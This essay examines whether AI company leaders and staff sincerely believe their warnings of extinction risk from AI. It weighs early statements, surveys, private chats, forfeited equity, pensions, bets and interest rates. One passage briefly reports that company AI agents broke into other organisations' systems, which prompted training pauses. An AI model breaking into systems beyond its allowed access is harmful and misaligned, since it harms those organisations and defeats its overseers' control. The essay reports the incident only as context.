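Alexander replied to the cynics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), calling the marketing and capture stories "clearly false". He is not neutral, since he helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*. His best evidence is that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell.

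In October 2013, Dario Amodei took part in a long written debate about AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. He didn't work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he started an AI company. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

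Amodei's current proposals also have a history. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he worried about how to get competing AI organisations to cooperate on safety. The policy adviser he hired that year suggested a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body. Amodei therefore did not invent the idea of coordination to help Anthropic's share sale nine years later.

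This evidence makes it very unlikely that these men made up their concern to promote their companies. Altman's case is the weakest of the three, since ten months is not long and he may already have been thinking about a laboratory. In the same post he hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and as the later head of one of the companies he could easily count himself among the good guys.

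The old statements are much less useful for judging a current number. Amodei's 25% is recent, and someone who was worried in 2013 could believe 5% or 50% today. Little can be read into casual remarks like Altman's early ones. In June 2015 he said that AI "will most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. If he was serious, "most likely" means over 50%. Some people think he was joking, in which case it implies no particular probability, but Alexander thinks he was being completely honest.

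A founder's early concern may also help explain why he became a founder. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) argues that people who warned about superintelligence inspired the creation of OpenAI and its rivals by spreading the belief that it was achievable and supremely powerful. On this account, sincere warnings promoted the technology against the wishes of the people who gave them. If so, agreement among the heads of AI companies is weaker evidence about the risk than it looks, because people who thought AI would never amount to much were unlikely to start such companies.

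### Whether people without a stake agree

Alexander also argues that experts with no ties to AI companies are just as worried. He cites the AI Impacts survey, in which about half of the researchers gave a probability of 10% or more, and adds that 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. The researchers answered anonymously, so they had little to gain from giving a high number.

The survey undermines the idea that the companies invented the fear. It is less clear that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because the comparison requires asking both groups the same question, and the survey probably missed many people at the leading companies. Field's small survey gives Alexander's view some support, since industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated.

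His named examples are harder to classify. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and started a non-profit, but *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026. That week Christiano said that OpenAI was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which a new board member would be unlikely to say if he were trying to sell the company's products.

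Agreement among a dozen people with the same funders and friends is weaker evidence than agreement among a dozen who reached their views separately, even if they are all sincere. Amuse on X points out that Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, is also associated with a fund that recommended more than $2 million in 2025 for the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's posts. A rich man sincerely worried about AI might well fund both a laboratory he thought careful and people to sound the alarm.

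Some experts outside the big companies disagree entirely. Sara Hooker, who used to work with Google and co-founded Adaption, a smaller AI company, says in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that she worries about misinformation and unequal access to AI. She thinks calls for a slowdown let a few large companies dictate the pace, which she has a commercial interest in resisting.

### What staff say to one another

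Private conversations are closer to a direct test of belief, because people who voiced these fears only as marketing would have little reason to repeat them to colleagues. *New York Times* journalists saw messages that Anthropic employees exchanged after Coxon resigned. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote. "It's just public-facing now." Another wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public". *The Straits Times* reported that a dozen employees of several companies described encrypted chats and private dinners about the risks.

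These messages are good evidence that many people at Anthropic say in private what Coxon said in public, but they don't show what probabilities those people hold. A company chat isn't completely private, since colleagues and managers can read it, and someone who wants to fit in has the same reason to agree there as at lunch. The *Times* also relied on employees who were willing to talk to it, and worried employees may have been more willing.

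The BBC found employees who reacted very differently. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian account of its interviews, reports that some people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind answered the warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the fear was exaggerated because so little detail or evidence supported it. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

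Both reports can be accurate, because the messages in the *Times* came from Anthropic and the BBC's sceptics had worked elsewhere. Coxon thought the two companies he knew had different attitudes. The BBC also interviewed Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and whose comments support the view that the worried employees are sincere. He said people in the industry had discussed the idea for many years and had not woken up the previous week thinking that AI would kill everyone.

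Companies also address investors, who can sue over what they were told. The Standard, citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic planned to warn people buying its shares of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This makes it harder to argue that Anthropic warns the public of a danger and denies it to investors. But lawyers include remote dangers in documents for investors to protect the company, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks extinction is.

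### What it cost to speak

People's claims are more believable when they risk money to make them. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he thought refusing might cost him about $2 million in shares. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* cites a report by Vox that departing employees who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had earned. Altman then promised to change the paperwork, and OpenAI later said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

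Kokotajlo's expectations when he refused matter more than whether he finally lost the money. If he thought he had an even chance of losing it, he gave up about $1 million in expected value for the freedom to speak. That is hard to explain as marketing for OpenAI. But it doesn't confirm that he believed the 80% chance of extinction that Alexander attributes to him, because someone who put the chance at 5% and thought speaking would help might have made the same choice.

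Alexander says Coxon likely gave up "millions of dollars" in equity. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about two months, so he may have given up shares he expected to earn rather than shares he owned, but that is still a real cost with a share sale approaching. Kantrowitz describes benefits that could offset it, such as book deals and jobs with lobby groups. Few of those jobs are likely to pay as well as Anthropic, so money alone seems a poor explanation for leaving, though a wish for fame or influence is harder to rule out.

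Promising to give up money is much easier than giving it up. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would really do so when the share sale brought in billions. He may be sincere, but his willingness is untested because nobody has offered him that exchange.

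Hooker asks why Altman and Amodei, who control the technology, don't act on their fears in their daily work. Coxon says people at Anthropic believe nobody else will behave responsibly, so they must get there first. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of DeepMind told Palisade Research's interviewers he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk.

This reasoning is coherent. If a researcher thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if she leaves and 19.9% if she stays, she should stay, however frightened she is. But someone with a large salary also has a financial motive to accept this reasoning. The philosopher Carissa Véliz suggests in The Irish Times that executives with fortunes and bunkers may overestimate their own safety, in which case they could sincerely expect a disaster and still not fear it enough to stop.

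Companies have also begun to accept delays that cost them money in a close race. OpenAI paused some of its training, and Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But both companies had seen their agents break into other organisations' systems that summer, so they had ample reason to slow down even if nobody there believed in a risk of extinction. Kokotajlo doubts that the companies' new caution will achieve much. He told the Associated Press that the talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the public's wish for action.

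### Savings, bets and interest rates

The Irish Times jokingly asks why anyone would pay into a pension with a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everybody. Pension saving is a reasonable test of belief, since people who expect to die soon should save less, but at 10% the test is very weak. If a person has a 10% chance of dying before she can spend her savings, each $100 is worth about $90 to her in expectation, and even a modest employer contribution will more than make up the difference. A researcher who believes Hubinger's figure can sensibly keep her pension, while one who believed Roman Yampolskiy's 99%, and expected to die before she retired, would have little reason to.

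Betting runs into the difficulty that nobody can collect after extinction. The pessimist therefore has to receive her money first and repay it if humanity survives. Suppose a sceptic gives her $1,000 today, to be repaid in ten years, when both could otherwise borrow and lend at 3% a year. If she cares only about the money and would have no use for it after extinction, the most she should agree to repay depends on her belief as follows:

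| Her probability of extinction within ten years | Most she should agree to repay | Equivalent yearly interest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,344 | 3.0% |
| 10% | $1,493 | 4.1% |
| 50% | $2,688 | 10.4% |
| 95% | $26,878 | 39% |

Someone who puts the probability at 10% would accept an interest rate only about one percentage point higher than someone who puts it at zero, and ordinary differences in patience or debt could easily hide that gap. It is harder to explain why someone who claims 95% would turn down a ten-year loan at 15%, though she may not want to owe money to a stranger, and the stranger may doubt that she will repay it. Such loans, like pension decisions, are most informative about people who give very high probabilities and early dates.

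The same reasoning applies to whole economies. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish use long-term interest rates to infer what investors expect from AI. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect the available information.) People have less reason to save if they expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them. They therefore save less and want to borrow more, which raises interest rates.

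A standard formula shows the size of each effect:

$$r \approx \rho + \delta + \gamma g$$

Here $r$ is the interest rate after inflation, $\rho$ is people's impatience, $\delta$ is the yearly chance of extinction, $g$ is the growth of consumption, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer. If $\gamma$ is 1 and everyone expected growth to jump from 2% to 10% a year, interest rates would rise by eight percentage points. If instead everyone came to believe in a 10% chance of extinction over ten years, $\delta$ would be about 1% a year and rates would rise by about one point.

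Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that interest rates were too low for markets to expect either kind of transformation within 30 years. The conclusion is stronger for explosive growth than for a 10% risk of extinction, because government borrowing or central bank policy can also move rates by a percentage point. Their essay predates GPT-4, and investors may have changed their minds since.

Interest rates are even weaker evidence of whether Hubinger or Amodei is sincere. They reflect the beliefs of everyone who lends and borrows, and a few thousand worried researchers are too small a group to move them. A researcher who thinks the market is wrong could bet that rates will rise, but she will profit only if other investors come to agree with her while she can still spend the money. If she expects AI to kill everyone with little warning, she may hold that belief sincerely and still see no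 point in betting. To learn what AI researchers believe from their finances, someone would have to compare the savings and debts of researchers who give high estimates with those of researchers of similar age and income who give low ones.

### Sincere people can be wrong

Private messages, old statements and financial sacrifices make it hard to believe that the best-known warnings are simply invented. Serazio's more modest claim is consistent with this, because he never said that the speakers were insincere. A company can benefit from a warning that its chief executive believes, and it can choose when to repeat it. The evidence about particular numbers is weaker, and it doesn't rule out that someone who believes 8% rounds it up to 10%, or that someone who believes 40% says 25%.

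An honest estimate can still be wrong, so proving that Hubinger means what he says wouldn't make his number more accurate. Kantrowitz accepts that many people in Silicon Valley are sincerely afraid, but he calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and their percentages guesswork. Hooker recalls that people at OpenAI once thought GPT-2, a language model that now looks primitive, was too dangerous to release. They may have been sincere, and perhaps sensible to be careful with something new, but the danger they feared seems small today. Tetlock's experts were overconfident even when only a researcher would see their answers.

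Having a motive for giving an estimate does not make the estimate less accurate. According to SMARTmania, Mary Phuong of DeepMind invites her audience to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. A roofer who predicts a leak next winter also stands to gain from the repair, but the homeowner can inspect the roof or ask someone who won't get the job. Nobody can check a prediction of extinction by inspection, which is probably why people argue so much about motives.

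Public attention can also distort the picture when everybody is honest. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 employees. A hundred of them believe the chance of extinction is 50%, and the other 900 believe it is 5%. The people who are more frightened have more reason to speak up, so 20% of them do, compared with 2% of the rest. The public then hears from 20 people who say 50% and 18 who say 5%:

| | Median estimate | Mean estimate |
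|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 employees | 5% | 9.5% |
| The 38 who speak publicly | 50% | 29% |

Every speaker in this example is sincere, and their private messages would confirm it, but the public would still think the typical employee is ten times as worried as she really is. If reporters prefer to quote the people who say 50%, the gap will widen. Pressure to sound calm could reverse the effect by silencing the most worried people. To find out which is happening at a real company, someone would have to survey all its employees anonymously and compare their answers with what the public has heard.
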